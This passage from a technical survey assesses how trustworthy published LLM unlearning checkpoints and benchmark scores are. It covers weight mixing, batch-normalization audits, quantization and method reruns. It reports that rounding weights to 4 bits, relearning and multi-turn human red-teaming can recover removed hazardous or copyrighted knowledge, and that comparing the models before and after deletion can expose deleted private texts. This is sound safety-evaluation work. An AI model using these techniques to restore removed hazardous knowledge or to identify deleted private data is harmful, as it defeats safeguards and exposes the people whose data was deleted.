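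Selecting runs by a combined score has another weakness. When every run that forgets something also does serious damage, this method selects a run that did almost nothing. For example, Zhu and colleagues' keyword checkpoint was the best RMU run they found with that forget set, yet it had barely changed. Their formula gives it a utility score of about 1, compared with 0 for the untouched model and an average of 28 for RMU with the expert papers. About half of that 1 comes from slightly higher scores on general tests, which are probably noise.

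### Mixing weights to match utility

Two checkpoints are hard to compare if one has forgotten more and the other has kept more utility. Wang and colleagues deal with this by weakening each checkpoint until its utility reaches a common level, and only then comparing how much each has forgotten. They do this by mixing the checkpoint's weights with those of its starting model:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta=\theta_0+\alpha\,(\theta-\theta_0),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

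Here $\theta_0$ is the starting model and $\theta$ the checkpoint. At $\alpha=0$ the mixture is the starting model, and at $\alpha=1$ it is the checkpoint. If unlearning moved a weight from 2.0 to 3.0, an $\alpha$ of 0.4 puts it at 2.4. Wang and colleagues use the largest $\alpha$ for which

$$\text{ES}_{\text{retain}}(\theta_\alpha)>\tau\,\text{ES}_{\text{retain}}(\theta_0),$$

where $\text{ES}_{\text{retain}}$ is the Extraction Strength on the retain set and $\tau$ is the share of it that the model has to keep, such as 0.9.

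Suppose a starting model scores 0.80 on both the retain set and the forget set. With $\tau=0.9$, each mixture has to stay above 0.72 on the retain set. (All the numbers in this table are invented.)

| Checkpoint | Retain set, as released | Forget set, as released | $\alpha$ | Retain set, mixed | Forget set, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.25 |

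As released, A has forgotten more than B, but much of that forgetting came from general damage to the model, and undoing the damage restores most of the knowledge. B is better when the two are compared at equal utility.

Gradient ascent behaved like A in one of the real tests. With 10 authors to forget, it brought Llama-2-7B's scores on both sets close to zero. After mixing, the model still had an Extraction Strength of 0.70 on the forget set, compared with 0.77 before unlearning and 0.11 for NPO. But with two authors to forget, gradient ascent did better than NPO, with 0.13 compared with NPO's 0.25.

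Mixing suits downloaded checkpoints because it requires no further unlearning. It is even simpler with an adapter, where the user can multiply the adapter's contribution by $\alpha$. Mixing does require the exact starting model, because with any other model $\theta-\theta_0$ would contain differences unrelated to unlearning. The starting model for a WMDP checkpoint is usually a public model such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For a TOFU checkpoint, it is the particular model that learned about the invented authors, and neither the base model nor someone else's fine-tuned version can replace it.

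The matching is also only approximate. With 20 authors to forget, Llama-2-7B's retain scores after mixing ranged from 0.70 for gradient ascent to 0.79 for RMU. Wang and colleagues show that scores change smoothly with $\alpha$ for four methods, not including RMU. RMU pushes representations towards a random point, so it is less clear that moving the weights part of the way would give part of the effect.

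In 2025, Dorna and colleagues further objected that Wang and colleagues measure both forgetting and utility by Extraction Strength alone, which ignores privacy and the fluency of the model's answers about the forgotten subject. They also objected that Wang and colleagues leave open whether the same metric may be used both to select a checkpoint and to rank the methods. They admit that their own benchmark has these limitations to a smaller degree.

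The lack of a privacy measure is the most serious of these problems, because a lower score on the forget set always counts as better. Mixing corrects for damage to the retain set but can still reward over-unlearning. On TOFU, users could avoid this by choosing the mixture whose forget-set score is closest to the retain-only model's, but WMDP has no retain-only model. The mixture is also a new model, so a relearning result for the original checkpoint does not apply to it.

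### When the recipe is unpublished

Some releases, such as OPTML Group's *NPO-ILU-WMDP-llama3-8b-instruct*, have no model card, and the file name gives only the method, the task and the base model. Users can still recover part of the recipe by subtracting the starting model's weights from the checkpoint's. If the difference is zero outside three layers, the run trained only those layers. If the difference in each changed matrix has a rank of about 16, apart from rounding, the run almost certainly used LoRA. The size of the difference roughly indicates how aggressive the unlearning was. None of this reveals the forget set, the seed or how many other runs the publisher discarded.

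Leaving out the forget set is the most damaging of these omissions, given how RMU performed with the keyword list. If a result is weak, the user should first check whether the checkpoint behaves any differently from its starting model. If forgetting looks complete, the user should check that the model can still write, since the diverged gradient-ascent models from 9parthupman could not.

Testing several releases of the same method on the same starting model also helps. At least three groups have released RMU versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with biology accuracies of about 26%, 27% and 70%. A rival method that scored 35% would seem to forget less than RMU if compared with the first checkpoint, but more if compared with the last. A paper that tests only one of these releases should name the exact file rather than just the method.

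## Do the numbers published with a checkpoint hold up when others rerun them?

Two groups can test the same checkpoint and get different scores. Jang et al. and Diamant et al. reported scores almost four points apart for Bau Lab's ELM model for Zephyr-7B. The gap could come from the prompt, the scoring rule or the way each group loaded the model, none of which is part of ELM. Shen and Li (2026), in *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint*, looked for such problems in 263 image classifiers, which are small enough to test in large numbers. They reproduced most of the published scores. But when they recomputed one part of the models that training does not set directly, forget-set accuracy changed noticeably in about a fifth of the models they checked.

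### Reproducing the scores first

Shen and Li found two releases with a table of each checkpoint's scores, which an outsider could reproduce. One was MU-Bench, which covers several media. They took its classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. The other accompanies Unlearning Comparator, and each of its models was meant to forget one CIFAR-10 category.

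The audit first ran each checkpoint exactly as released and included it only if its accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and the test images was within two percentage points of the published values. MU-Bench has 180 CIFAR-100 models, but 35 had no usable results file and 73 failed the benchmark's own criterion for successful unlearning. All but one of the remaining 72 passed the audit's entry test, as did 150 of the 205 CIFAR-10 models from MU-Bench and 42 of the 50 from Unlearning Comparator.

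Comparing a rerun with the published number can also reveal mistakes by the person who reruns the model. The CIFAR-100 starting model has a published test accuracy of 83.28%, and Shen and Li got the same figure when they resized and cropped the images as the release does. Two slightly different ways of preparing the images gave 82.17% and 81.31%. Without the published figure, anyone who used one of those could have mistaken the lower accuracy for damage from unlearning.

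All 63 CIFAR-10 models that failed, across both releases, were made with SalUn, a method that changes only the weights most involved with the forget set. For 54 of the 55 that failed in MU-Bench, retain and test accuracy matched the published values and only forget accuracy differed. A corrupted file or a loading error would probably have affected all three, so the publishers most likely scored a different set of images as the forget set. Neither release documents which images those were. In Unlearning Comparator, retain accuracy also differed for six of the ten SalUn models, so this explanation is less certain there.

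Shen and Li excluded the SalUn models that failed the entry test because they could not check a change in forget accuracy without first reproducing that accuracy. The failures reflect a gap in the documentation and are not evidence that SalUn fails to unlearn. They say their counts include no SalUn models, but two SalUn models from Unlearning Comparator passed the entry test, and one of them is in the paper's list of changed verdicts.

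The same test works for language models when the publisher gives scores for each checkpoint, as Che and colleagues and Rashkovits do. It requires one ordinary evaluation. Passing it does not confirm small differences between methods, though, because some of them are smaller than the two-point tolerance.

### Averages that training does not set

All the classifiers that Shen and Li refitted contain batch-normalization layers. Such a layer takes each feature that the network has computed, such as the response to a certain texture, and puts its values on a common scale:

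$$y=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta.$$

Here $x$ is the feature's value, $y$ is the layer's output, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ like any other weights. During training, the layer calculates the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ from the current batch of images and keeps a running average of each. The finished model uses these stored averages instead, since a user may submit only one image, so they affect every prediction even though they are not trained weights.

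Suppose a feature averages 2.0 in the starting model, and unlearning changes the earlier layers so that it now averages 2.6. If the stored mean is still 2.0, the normalization layer subtracts 0.6 too little from every value, which shifts the inputs to later layers. The model then performs worse than it would with the same weights and an updated mean.

An unlearning run can also overwrite good averages with bad ones. In some development runs for *PURGE* (2026), batches contained only images of the class to be forgotten. The stored averages came to describe only that class, and test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 21.6% within a few hundred steps. Freezing the averages during unlearning fixed the problem immediately. A retain-only model avoids the problem because all its averages come from retained data, so comparing it with an unlearned model partly compares their averages.

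To measure the effect, Shen and Li recomputed the averages from 8,000 retained images without changing any trained weights. They did this ten times for each of the 221 MU-Bench models that had passed the entry test, each time with newly selected images and new random crops. They counted a score as moved only if it rose by more than 1.2 points in all ten repetitions. This margin is the typical spread between MU-Bench runs that differ only in their seed. If a model's typical shift were exactly 1.2 points, the probability of all ten repetitions exceeding it would be only $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.001.

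By this standard, forget accuracy changed in 47 of the 221 models, retain accuracy in 39 and test accuracy in 40. The median change in forget accuracy in those 47 models was 2.2 points. The forget accuracy count depends on the margin, but not drastically. It would be 56 with a margin of 1.0 point and 31 with a margin of 1.5.

A method's average can hide these shifts. On CIFAR-100, forget accuracy rose by an average of 0.83 points for NegGrad, a form of gradient ascent, which is within the margin. Yet 8 of the 45 NegGrad models moved by more than 1.2 points. So did 12 of the 18 models made with bad teaching, which trains a model to imitate an incompetent one on the forget set. None of the eight random-label models did. Someone who downloads a single NegGrad checkpoint would have to refit it to learn whether its score is stable. All ten repetitions take less than 40 minutes on one GPU.

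### Outdated averages or surviving data?

The stored averages might still carry traces of the removed images, in which case these shifts would mean the deletion failed. Shen and Li tested this on 20 models, the ten with the largest shifts and the ten with the smallest. For each model, they computed the averages from sets of 8,000 images that differed in only one portion, which came either from other retained images or from the forget set.

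Including forget-set images in proportion to their share of the training data raised forget accuracy by 0.015 points, and including as many as possible raised it by 0.057 points. No model's accuracy changed by as much as half a point either way, so the choice of images for the averages hardly matters.

The distance between the released averages and the recomputed ones did vary with the shifts. In units of each feature's spread, the median distance was 0.0081 for the ten models that moved most and 0.0029 for the ten that moved least. Shen and Li conclude that the released averages are out of date because the weights changed during unlearning without a matching change in the averages.

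CF-k, one of the methods in Unlearning Comparator, fits this explanation. Its models keep the starting model's averages, which include the forgotten class, yet recomputing those averages moved its accuracy on the retained classes by only 0.05 points. The change should have been much larger if the forgotten class's data in the averages were the problem.

Shen and Li also trained pairs of models on photographs of house numbers. The two models in each pair had identical weights, but one had stopped updating its averages during further training. This lowered its test accuracy by 9.5 to 76 points, depending on the method. The 9.5-point loss came from fine-tuning on retained data alone, so outdated averages can seriously reduce accuracy even when training uses no forget-set images. Most of the models with frozen averages were too damaged for anyone to release, so these results don't show how large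 the problem usually is.

It is unclear why some methods leave older averages than others. Shen and Li read the published code and sorted the methods by whether they update the averages on batches that include forget-set images. Scores moved by an average of 1.9 points for the methods that do and 0.03 points for those that never do. But whether the averages update is a setting in the training loop, and another programmer could set it differently for the same method. Part of an apparent difference between two methods may therefore come from how they were programmed.

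### How often does the verdict change?

MU-Bench counts unlearning as successful if the model classifies the forgotten images about as well as images it has never seen:

$$|A_F-A_T|\le 0.05,$$

where $A_F$ is accuracy on the forget set and $A_T$ accuracy on the test images. One bad-teaching model, which had to forget 2% of the CIFAR-100 training data, had a gap of 0.0414 as released and passed. After Shen and Li recomputed its averages, the gap was 0.0573 and the model failed, although none of its weights had changed.

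Recomputing the averages changed 14 such verdicts in MU-Bench, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Twelve of these changes remained when Shen and Li started from the published scores instead of their own reproductions. Even models that had unlearned nothing moved by up to about 0.74 points, so Shen and Li then checked whether each model ended up far enough beyond the limit to rule out an ordinary side effect of recomputing. The bad-teaching model just misses this standard, at 0.73 points beyond the limit.

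Only two of the verdicts, both on CIFAR-10 models, met that standard and also changed in all ten repetitions. Two Unlearning Comparator models also exceeded the limit by enough, but Shen and Li did not repeat those tests ten times. The audit shows that an unrecorded choice can decide whether a model passes, but it gives no reason to think that this happens often. When Shen and Li trained 45 more models to score close to the limit, 20 of the scores moved by more than the margin for that group, but no verdict changed.

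Comparisons between methods held up even better. No pair of methods changed order on forget accuracy, and only 3 of 32 pairs did on test accuracy. The main risk is in relying on one checkpoint whose score is near a threshold.

Shen and Li write that Kalani and colleagues found larger effects in a paper published at about the same time. The same operation changed forget accuracy by as much as 78 points in models that Kalani and colleagues had trained themselves. In the public releases, Shen and Li saw changes about that large only in models that had already failed their release's own criterion.

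Recomputed scores can also be wrong. In an early version of the audit, Shen and Li prepared the images as they would for testing rather than training, and the largest average shift for any method came out at 5.0 points instead of 2.5. They recommend that publishers keep the original averages, report how the scores change when the averages are recomputed, and give the exact procedure. Of 19 unlearning papers that compared such classifiers with a retrained model, four mentioned the stored averages.

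Language models lack this mechanism because they use other kinds of normalization, which calculate the scale from each token's representation and store no averages from training. Their scores can still change between publication and someone else's test, but for other reasons.

### Loading a language model with fewer bits

The main reason is numerical precision, since users often load a 16-bit model with 8 or 4 bits. The simplest kind of quantization rounds each weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$:

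$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

where $N$ is the number of bits and the maximum is taken over a block of weights. If the largest weight in a block is 200, the step is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.56 with 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changed a weight from 3 to 5. With 4 bits, both values round to 0 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, they round to about 3.1 and 4.7, so most of it survives.

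A small change can survive rounding if it moves a weight across the boundary between two steps. If weights are spread evenly and the step is 25, a change of 2 would do this about 8% of the time. Rounding to 4 bits therefore erases most small changes and enlarges the few that cross a boundary.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) first reported how quantization affects unlearned language models. Unlearning tends to change a model's weights only slightly, because low learning rates and retain terms keep them close to their starting values. On MUSE, the methods with a retain term left an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge in place at full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Results with 8 bits were close to those at full precision. GPTQ and AWQ, two 4-bit techniques that use sample text to reduce rounding errors, made little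 difference on the news articles.

MUSE's verbatim score measures how closely a model continues a passage from the forget set. On the Harry Potter books, the KL variant of GradDiff lowered this score from 99.8 to 13.0, but it rose to 75.6 when Zhang and colleagues rounded the unlearned model's weights. They describe this as 89% of the original knowledge, dividing 75.6 by 85.3, the starting model's score after the same rounding. Dividing by the starting model's full-precision score of 99.8 gives 76%. Using the lower score is reasonable for testing whether any effect of unlearning survived, but it makes the recovery sound more complete than a user would find it.

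Utility also recovered, from 33.7 to 51.3, close to the rounded starting model's 50.5, which supports the explanation that rounding had largely undone the unlearning. The RMU checkpoint for the same books had a utility of 0 at full precision and 41.8 at 4 bits, while its verbatim score rose from 14.2 to 50.5. Two people testing the same RMU file at different precisions could therefore disagree about whether the model was ruined or still worked and retained much of Harry Potter.

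### Later results are mixed

Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) ran the same methods on MUSE in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* and got a very different pattern of results. The table compares verbatim scores on the Harry Potter books, where a lower score means more forgetting.

| Model | Zhang and colleagues, full precision | Zhang and colleagues, 4-bit | Abitante and colleagues, full precision | Abitante and colleagues, 4-bit |
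|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 94.8 |
| GradDiff | 0.0 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GradDiff, KL variant | 13.0 | 75.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 0.4 | 66.0 | 54.6 | 41.2 |
| NPO with a KL retain term | 12.4 | 70.9 | 51.4 | 38.7 |

Rounding brought no text back in the models trained by Abitante and colleagues. Two verbatim scores stayed at zero and the other two fell. They call their results consistent with the earlier explanation because most scores fell, but a lower verbatim score means less memorised text, which is the opposite of recovery. Their two NPO models had forgotten only about half as much as those of Zhang and colleagues, so there was less to bring back. Rounding also lowered the utility of both models by about ten points, so some of their apparent extra forgetting is probably general damage.

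The disagreement over GradDiff and its KL variant is harder to explain, since both groups had removed nearly all the text at full precision. Perhaps the runs by Abitante and colleagues changed the weights enough for the changes to survive rounding to 4 bits. If so, vulnerability to 4-bit loading depends on the training recipe rather than the method.

The two papers report different scores for the starting model on questions about the books, 59.4 in one and 47.1 in the other. They apparently used the same file, since its verbatim scores at full precision are almost identical. The model would have failed an entry test with a two-point tolerance before any unlearning or rounding. Zhang and colleagues also give two full-precision verbatim scores for their own KL model, 13.0 in one table and 23.8 in another, with the same 4-bit score in both. The recovery is large with either figure, but a reader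 trying to reproduce the model would not know which to aim for.

How a user loads an adapter also affects the results. Abitante and colleagues merged their LoRA adapters into the model before rounding, which made the results more stable. The utility of NPO with a retain loss fell only from 59.7 to 58.1 with LoRA, compared with 60.1 to 50.2 when they trained all the weights. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, instead kept the adapter separate and rounded its weights to 4 bits. On TOFU, accuracy on the forget set then rose from 0.008 to 0.151 for GradDiff and from 0.028 to 0.262 for gradient ascent. They found no such recovery at 4 bits when they merged the adapter first. A release that consists of an adapter, like Bau Lab's ELM for Llama-3, can therefore behave differently in 4 bits depending on whether the user merges the adapter before rounding.

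Khan and Sohel also conclude that 8-bit rounding is harmless, but their numbers are poor evidence for this. Every method has a forget accuracy of exactly 0.000 at 8 bits, including NPO, which had barely unlearned anything and scored 0.636 at full precision. Harmless rounding would have left NPO's score roughly unchanged, so the 8-bit test probably broke the models. Zhang and colleagues' results better support the claim.

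Two newer methods resist rounding better, according to the papers that introduce them. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery on MUSE or WMDP after rounding to 8 or 4 bits, although rounding to 4 bits reduced utility somewhat. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports mixed results for its method at 4 bits. The score on questions about the forgotten news articles rose from 19.4 to 28.8, still below the 33.1 of MUSE's retain-only model, while the score on questions about the books fell from 30.9 to 25.5.

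Such a fall is ambiguous, since rounding also lowered Extraction Strength and ROUGE in many of the TOFU models that Lee and colleagues tested. A fair comparison therefore requires testing the starting model and the retain-only model at the same precision as the checkpoint. On the MUSE news articles, rounding to 4 bits lowered the retain-only model's utility from 55.0 to 46.5. A 4-bit unlearned checkpoint that scored 46 would look damaged if compared with the unrounded retain-only model, even though it nearly matched the 4-bit version.

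Shen and Li also included a quantization test in their audit and found nothing. They tested 118 image models, 47 of them transformers, the architecture that language models also use. They rounded the values that pass between layers to 8 bits, which requires a scale for each set of values, and fitted those scales on sample images. When they used only retained images for this, no model's accuracy changed by more than 1.2 points.

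The null result does not conflict with the recovery that Zhang and colleagues found, because they rounded the weights themselves, and to 4 bits. It also concerns the choice of sample images, not precision. Switching to 8 bits did lower forget accuracy, by 1.65 points in the group of convolutional models, which is more than the audit's margin, and by 0.21 points in the transformers.

Even the same file at the same precision may not give exactly the same score twice. When Shen and Li compared two of their own runs on 70 models, the largest disagreement was one forget-set image that one model classified differently between runs, a difference of 0.03 percentage points. They traced it to batch size, which affects how the GPU carries out the arithmetic. A gap of several points between two groups' scores for the same checkpoint therefore needs another explanation.

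## When should methods be rerun under one protocol instead?

Published checkpoints can show that one released model forgets more than another, but showing that one method is better usually requires training new models. New runs can apply every method to every base model, with equal tuning, the same data and several seeds. In *RapidUn* (2025), for example, the new method and the four methods it is compared with share a starting model, data and adapter design, so only their objectives differ. *Confess What You Know* (2026) repeated its tests with three seeds, on a text model and on one that also takes images, and found largely the same trends each time.

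### What can go wrong with a common protocol?

The main drawback is the computing and money required, much of it for tuning. According to *UnlearningSoup* (2026), the best settings for one dataset or model are not the best for another, so adding a base model means tuning every method again. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) did not run a full search on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct because it would have taken too much computing. It tuned each method on a 1B model, reused those settings on the larger model and retuned only the learning rate. This saves a lot of computing, but a method whose other settings transfer badly will look worse than it is. Testing is also expensive. One final evaluation cost about $180 in fees for the language model that graded the answers.

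Whoever reruns a method may also do it badly. RapidUn's developers reimplemented its rivals and gave every method a comparable training budget, but they presumably knew best how to set up their own. If a rerun does much worse than the developer's released checkpoint on the same base model, the reimplementation is probably at fault.

Using the same settings for every method can also be unfair. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that most benchmarks for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, train all methods with one shared configuration. It compared RMU with the KL variant of GradDiff on LLaVA-1.5-7B and concluded that methods do not work in the same range of settings. Without tuning, many configurations reduced performance on the retain set as much as on the forget set. After a separate search for each method, the strongest configurations clearly reduced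 performance more on the forget set than on the retain set.

*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) had to make exceptions to its common settings. It ran eleven methods on Llama models of four sizes, from one to eight billion weights, and used the same learning rate and batch size for most of them. Gradient ascent and CEU have losses without a lower bound and would have ruined their models in the full ten epochs, so it stopped them after 1 to 2.5 epochs. Stopping them early was sensible, but a method that collapses more slowly might also have benefited from it.

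### What did three reruns find?

Scale AI reran only one method, RMU, when it tested how well several defences withstand people who spread a harmful request over multiple turns of conversation. Li and colleagues had applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, but the other defences all used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so Scale AI applied RMU to Llama "to standardize defenses". The human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, against defences with reported single-digit success rates under automated attacks. They also recovered biosecurity knowledge from the RMU model. Because the defences shared a base model, the choice of base model can't explain any difference between RMU and the others. But Scale AI tested RMU on biosecurity questions rather than HarmBench, so the results can't be used to rank it against them.

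Scale AI's search may also have been too narrow. Three of the four settings it tuned ended at the top of the grid (400 batches, a retain weight of 5,000 and a learning rate of 0.0002), so higher values might have worked better. Scale AI also kept the layers that Li and colleagues had used, without searching for better ones on Llama.

The twelve-method benchmark, *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, first appeared in October 2025. Fan, Wang and colleagues ran every method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with biosecurity texts as the forget set and Wikitext as the retain set. They sorted the methods into three groups.

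| Group | What the methods do | Methods | Best in group | Overall place of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation misalignment | disrupt internal representations of the forget set | RMU, representation rerouting, RMU+LAT, TAR | RMU | 1 |
| Rejection-based | train the model to refuse or plead ignorance | ELM, DPO, IDK+AP | DPO | 2 |
| Divergence-driven | push predictions away from the original model's | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM | SimNPO | 3 |

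The overall ranking combines forgetting and utility, and Fan and colleagues measured each with both multiple-choice and written answers. The divergence-driven methods generally did best on forgetting alone, but they ranked last overall because they damaged the model's writing much more than the other methods did.

The methods ranked differently under different attacks on the finished models. When Fan and colleagues retrained the models on part of the forget set, the divergence-driven methods generally recovered less than the others. Training on unrelated tasks, such as school mathematics, could reverse this order, with NPO recovering more than RMU on the multiple-choice questions. RMU+LAT did not consistently improve on RMU, which agrees with the results from the LLM-GAT checkpoints.

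Members of the same research group had developed SimNPO, NPO+SAM and NPO+IRM. All three are divergence-driven methods, the category that came last overall, so a bias towards the group's own methods cannot explain RMU's lead.

The study also produced new checkpoints for others to download. OPTML Group's Unlearn-FullStack collection has eight items, including the NPO-ILU model that has no model card.

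Open-MMUnlearning, from October 2026, compares ten methods on MLLMU-Bench, a privacy benchmark for multimodal models, with 10% of the data as the forget set. Chen and colleagues trained 150 configurations in all. For each method, they chose the checkpoint with the highest average of forget quality and utility, then tested its robustness. The overall score is the mean of forget quality, utility and robustness. Four of the methods are specific to multimodal models. MIP-Editor and MMUnlearner change only the parts of the network most involved with the target, MANU prunes neurons, and SMFA removes harmful changes from an adapter.

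| Model | Configurations | Forget quality | Utility | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 0.687 | 0.421 | 0.759 | 0.622 |
| Retain-only model | – | 0.696 | 0.444 | 0.776 | 0.638 |
| GradDiff | 9 | 0.781 | 0.400 | 0.760 | 0.647 |
| MIP-Editor | 27 | 0.717 | 0.451 | 0.773 | 0.647 |
| UNDIAL | 27 | 0.722 | 0.454 | 0.745 | 0.640 |
| RMU | 27 | 0.707 | 0.428 | 0.760 | 0.632 |
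| MMUnlearner | 9 | 0.739 | 0.411 | 0.745 | 0.632 |
| NPO | 27 | 0.749 | 0.382 | 0.757 | 0.630 |
| MANU | 3 | 0.684 | 0.439 | 0.758 | 0.627 |
| KL variant of GradDiff | 9 | 0.694 | 0.391 | 0.767 | 0.617 |
| Gradient ascent | 3 | 0.774 | 0.066 | 0.881 | 0.574 |
| SMFA | 9 | 0.712 | 0.148 | 0.778 | 0.546 |

These overall scores are a weak basis for a ranking. The starting model scores higher than three of the methods even though it has unlearned nothing. Three methods also score higher than the retain-only model, which never learned the material. The scores of the starting model and the retain-only model differ by only 0.016.

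GradDiff shares first place partly because it damaged knowledge the model was supposed to keep. Accuracy on classification questions fell from 39% to 4% on the forget set, but also from 37% to below 1% on one of the retain sets.

SMFA's last place may reflect a faulty run. The model scored zero on six of seven general benchmarks, although the method is supposed to protect general abilities. If it had kept the starting model's scores on those seven benchmarks, its overall score would have been 0.632, level with RMU and MMUnlearner.

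The tuning was also uneven, since some methods had nine times as many configurations as others. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they selected checkpoints on the same data they used for the reported scores, which may make those scores too high.

### Is the order the same on other models?

Neither benchmark shows whether its full ranking would hold on another model. Fan and colleagues repeated only NPO and RMU on a second base, Qwen2.5-14B, and describe this as a targeted check. On multiple-choice biology questions, the two methods caused similar amounts of forgetting on each base. The NPO and RMU models scored 28% and 27% on Llama, and 36% and 32% on Qwen. RMU preserved far more of the model's ability to write on both bases. On Qwen, the RMU model solved 90% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, while the NPO model solved none.

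The robustness results also agree across the two base models, with RMU holding up better against training on unrelated tasks and NPO against relearning. Relearning on Qwen brought accuracy back to 69% for NPO and 79% for RMU. The size of the differences can still change with the base model. RMU's lead on MMLU was 14 points on Llama but only 4 on Qwen.

The Open-MMUnlearning software supports eight models from four families, but its ranking covers only one setting. Chen and colleagues do not name the base model used for the ranking or give results for each model, and they warn that the order may change on other models. GradDiff, NPO and RMU appear in both benchmarks. RMU ranks first of the twelve methods in the other benchmark, but below GradDiff in Open-MMUnlearning. This difference is not evidence that the order depends on the model family, because the tasks, models and scores also differ.

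### Test the measure before the method

New runs can also show whether a measure of forgetting works. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on 1,000 texts, 200 of which were the forget set. They repeated the fine-tuning without those 200 to get a retain-only model. To measure forgetting, they used a membership test that divides a model's loss on each text by the base model's loss. The AUC measures how well this ratio separates the forget set from texts not used in fine-tuning.

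A sound test should give the retrained model an AUC near 0.5, the chance level, because that model never saw the forget set in fine-tuning. Gulati and Wunder accept a test only if the average over three seeds is between 0.45 and 0.55. On ArxivMIA, a collection of paper abstracts, the averages were 0.474 for Llama and 0.473 for Qwen. On BookMIA, a collection of text from books, they were 0.122 and 0.257, so even exact unlearning would have failed that test.

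The problem on BookMIA, at least for Qwen, seems to have been that the comparison texts came from different books. Training on the other 800 texts presumably also made the forget set easier to predict, because both came from the same pool. When Gulati and Wunder drew the comparison texts from that pool too, Qwen's AUC rose to 0.523.

Once a test has passed, they apply four checks to each unlearned checkpoint:

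1. **Membership:** the AUC is between 0.45 and 0.55.
2. **Targeted shift:** the loss on the forget set has moved at least half as far as retraining would move it, while the loss on the retain set has moved by no more than 20% of that distance.
3. **Utility:** perplexity, the exponential of the loss, has risen by at most 10% on both the retain set and held-out text.
4. **Valid run:** training finished without an infinite or undefined loss, or a loss above 20 on any batch.

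For a set of texts $P$, the targeted shift is

$$\text{TSF}(P)=\frac{\mathcal L(\theta_{\text{un}};P)-\mathcal L(\theta_{\text{ft}};P)}{\mathcal L(\theta_{\text{rt}};D_f)-\mathcal L(\theta_{\text{ft}};D_f)},$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the average loss, $D_f$ the forget set, and $\theta_{\text{un}}$, $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ and $\theta_{\text{rt}}$ the unlearned, starting and retrained models. Suppose retraining raises the loss on the forget set from 2.0 to 2.5, and unlearning raises it to 2.4. The shift is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, which is enough. If unlearning also raises the loss on the retain set by 0.15, the shift there is 0.30, which is too much. The checkpoint also fails the utility check, because its perplexity on the retain set has risen by 16%.

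Each checkpoint has to pass all four checks, so a good result with one seed cannot make up for a failure with another. On ArxivMIA with Llama, the retrained model passed with all three seeds. No configuration of the three approximate methods passed. These methods were a version of GradDiff, NPO with a retain term, and SCRUB, which trains a model to imitate the starting model on the retain set and differ from it on the forget set.

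The membership test alone would have been badly misleading. At four of the seven learning rates in one GradDiff sweep, the test's average AUC was near 0.5, but perplexity on the retain set had increased by a factor of between 13 and 49 million. Averages over seeds can also mislead. At one learning rate, the averages met the limits for targeted shift and utility, but only one of the three checkpoints met both.

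Gulati and Wunder also measured how far the loss moves when nothing is deleted. The loss on the forget set shifted by 0.001 when they repeated the original fine-tuning with a new seed, and by 0.13 when they trained the model on 200 new texts. The required shift of 0.5 is well above both. The thresholds are engineering choices, however, and the experiments cover only small models trained with adapters. The retrained models also had fewer training steps than the starting models (150 instead of 186), which may explain part of the difference between them.

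### Which checks work on a downloaded model?

Someone who has only the unlearned checkpoint cannot complete any of the four checks or the initial test of the measure. Some of these become possible when the starting and retain-only models are also public.

| Step | What it requires besides the checkpoint | WMDP checkpoint | OpenUnlearning checkpoint on TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of the measure | base model, retrained models from several seeds, suitable comparison texts | no | partly |
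| Membership | base model, forget set, comparison texts, a measure that has passed | no valid verdict | yes, if the measure passes |
| Targeted shift | starting model and retrained model | no | yes |
| Utility | starting model, retain set, held-out text | yes | yes |
| Valid run | training log | no | no |

For TOFU, Dorna and colleagues have published the starting model and retain-only models, and each forget set has matching held-out data. The retain-only models differ in settings, not just seeds, so they allow only an approximate test of the measure. A user can check that a downloaded model's loss is finite now, but needs the training log to know what happened during the run.

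Publishing the starting model is harmless when the deleted data describes invented authors, but risky when the data is private. Someone with the models from before and after deletion can check a list of candidate texts to see which ones' loss changed most. When Gulati and Wunder tried this on retrained models, it separated deleted texts from retained ones with an AUC above 0.99. When deletions are rare, though, many of the flagged texts would be false positives. With one deleted text for every hundred others, they project that only 37% to 79% of the texts flagged by their two best detectors would have been deleted.

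### A design for three methods and two base models

A researcher might want to know whether RMU+LAT or TAR makes biology knowledge harder to relearn than plain RMU, on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. Public checkpoints exist for five of the six combinations of method and model.

| Method | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | LLM-GAT, Scale AI | CAIS |
| RMU+LAT | LLM-GAT | LLM-LAT |
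| TAR | LLM-GAT, Lapis Labs | missing |

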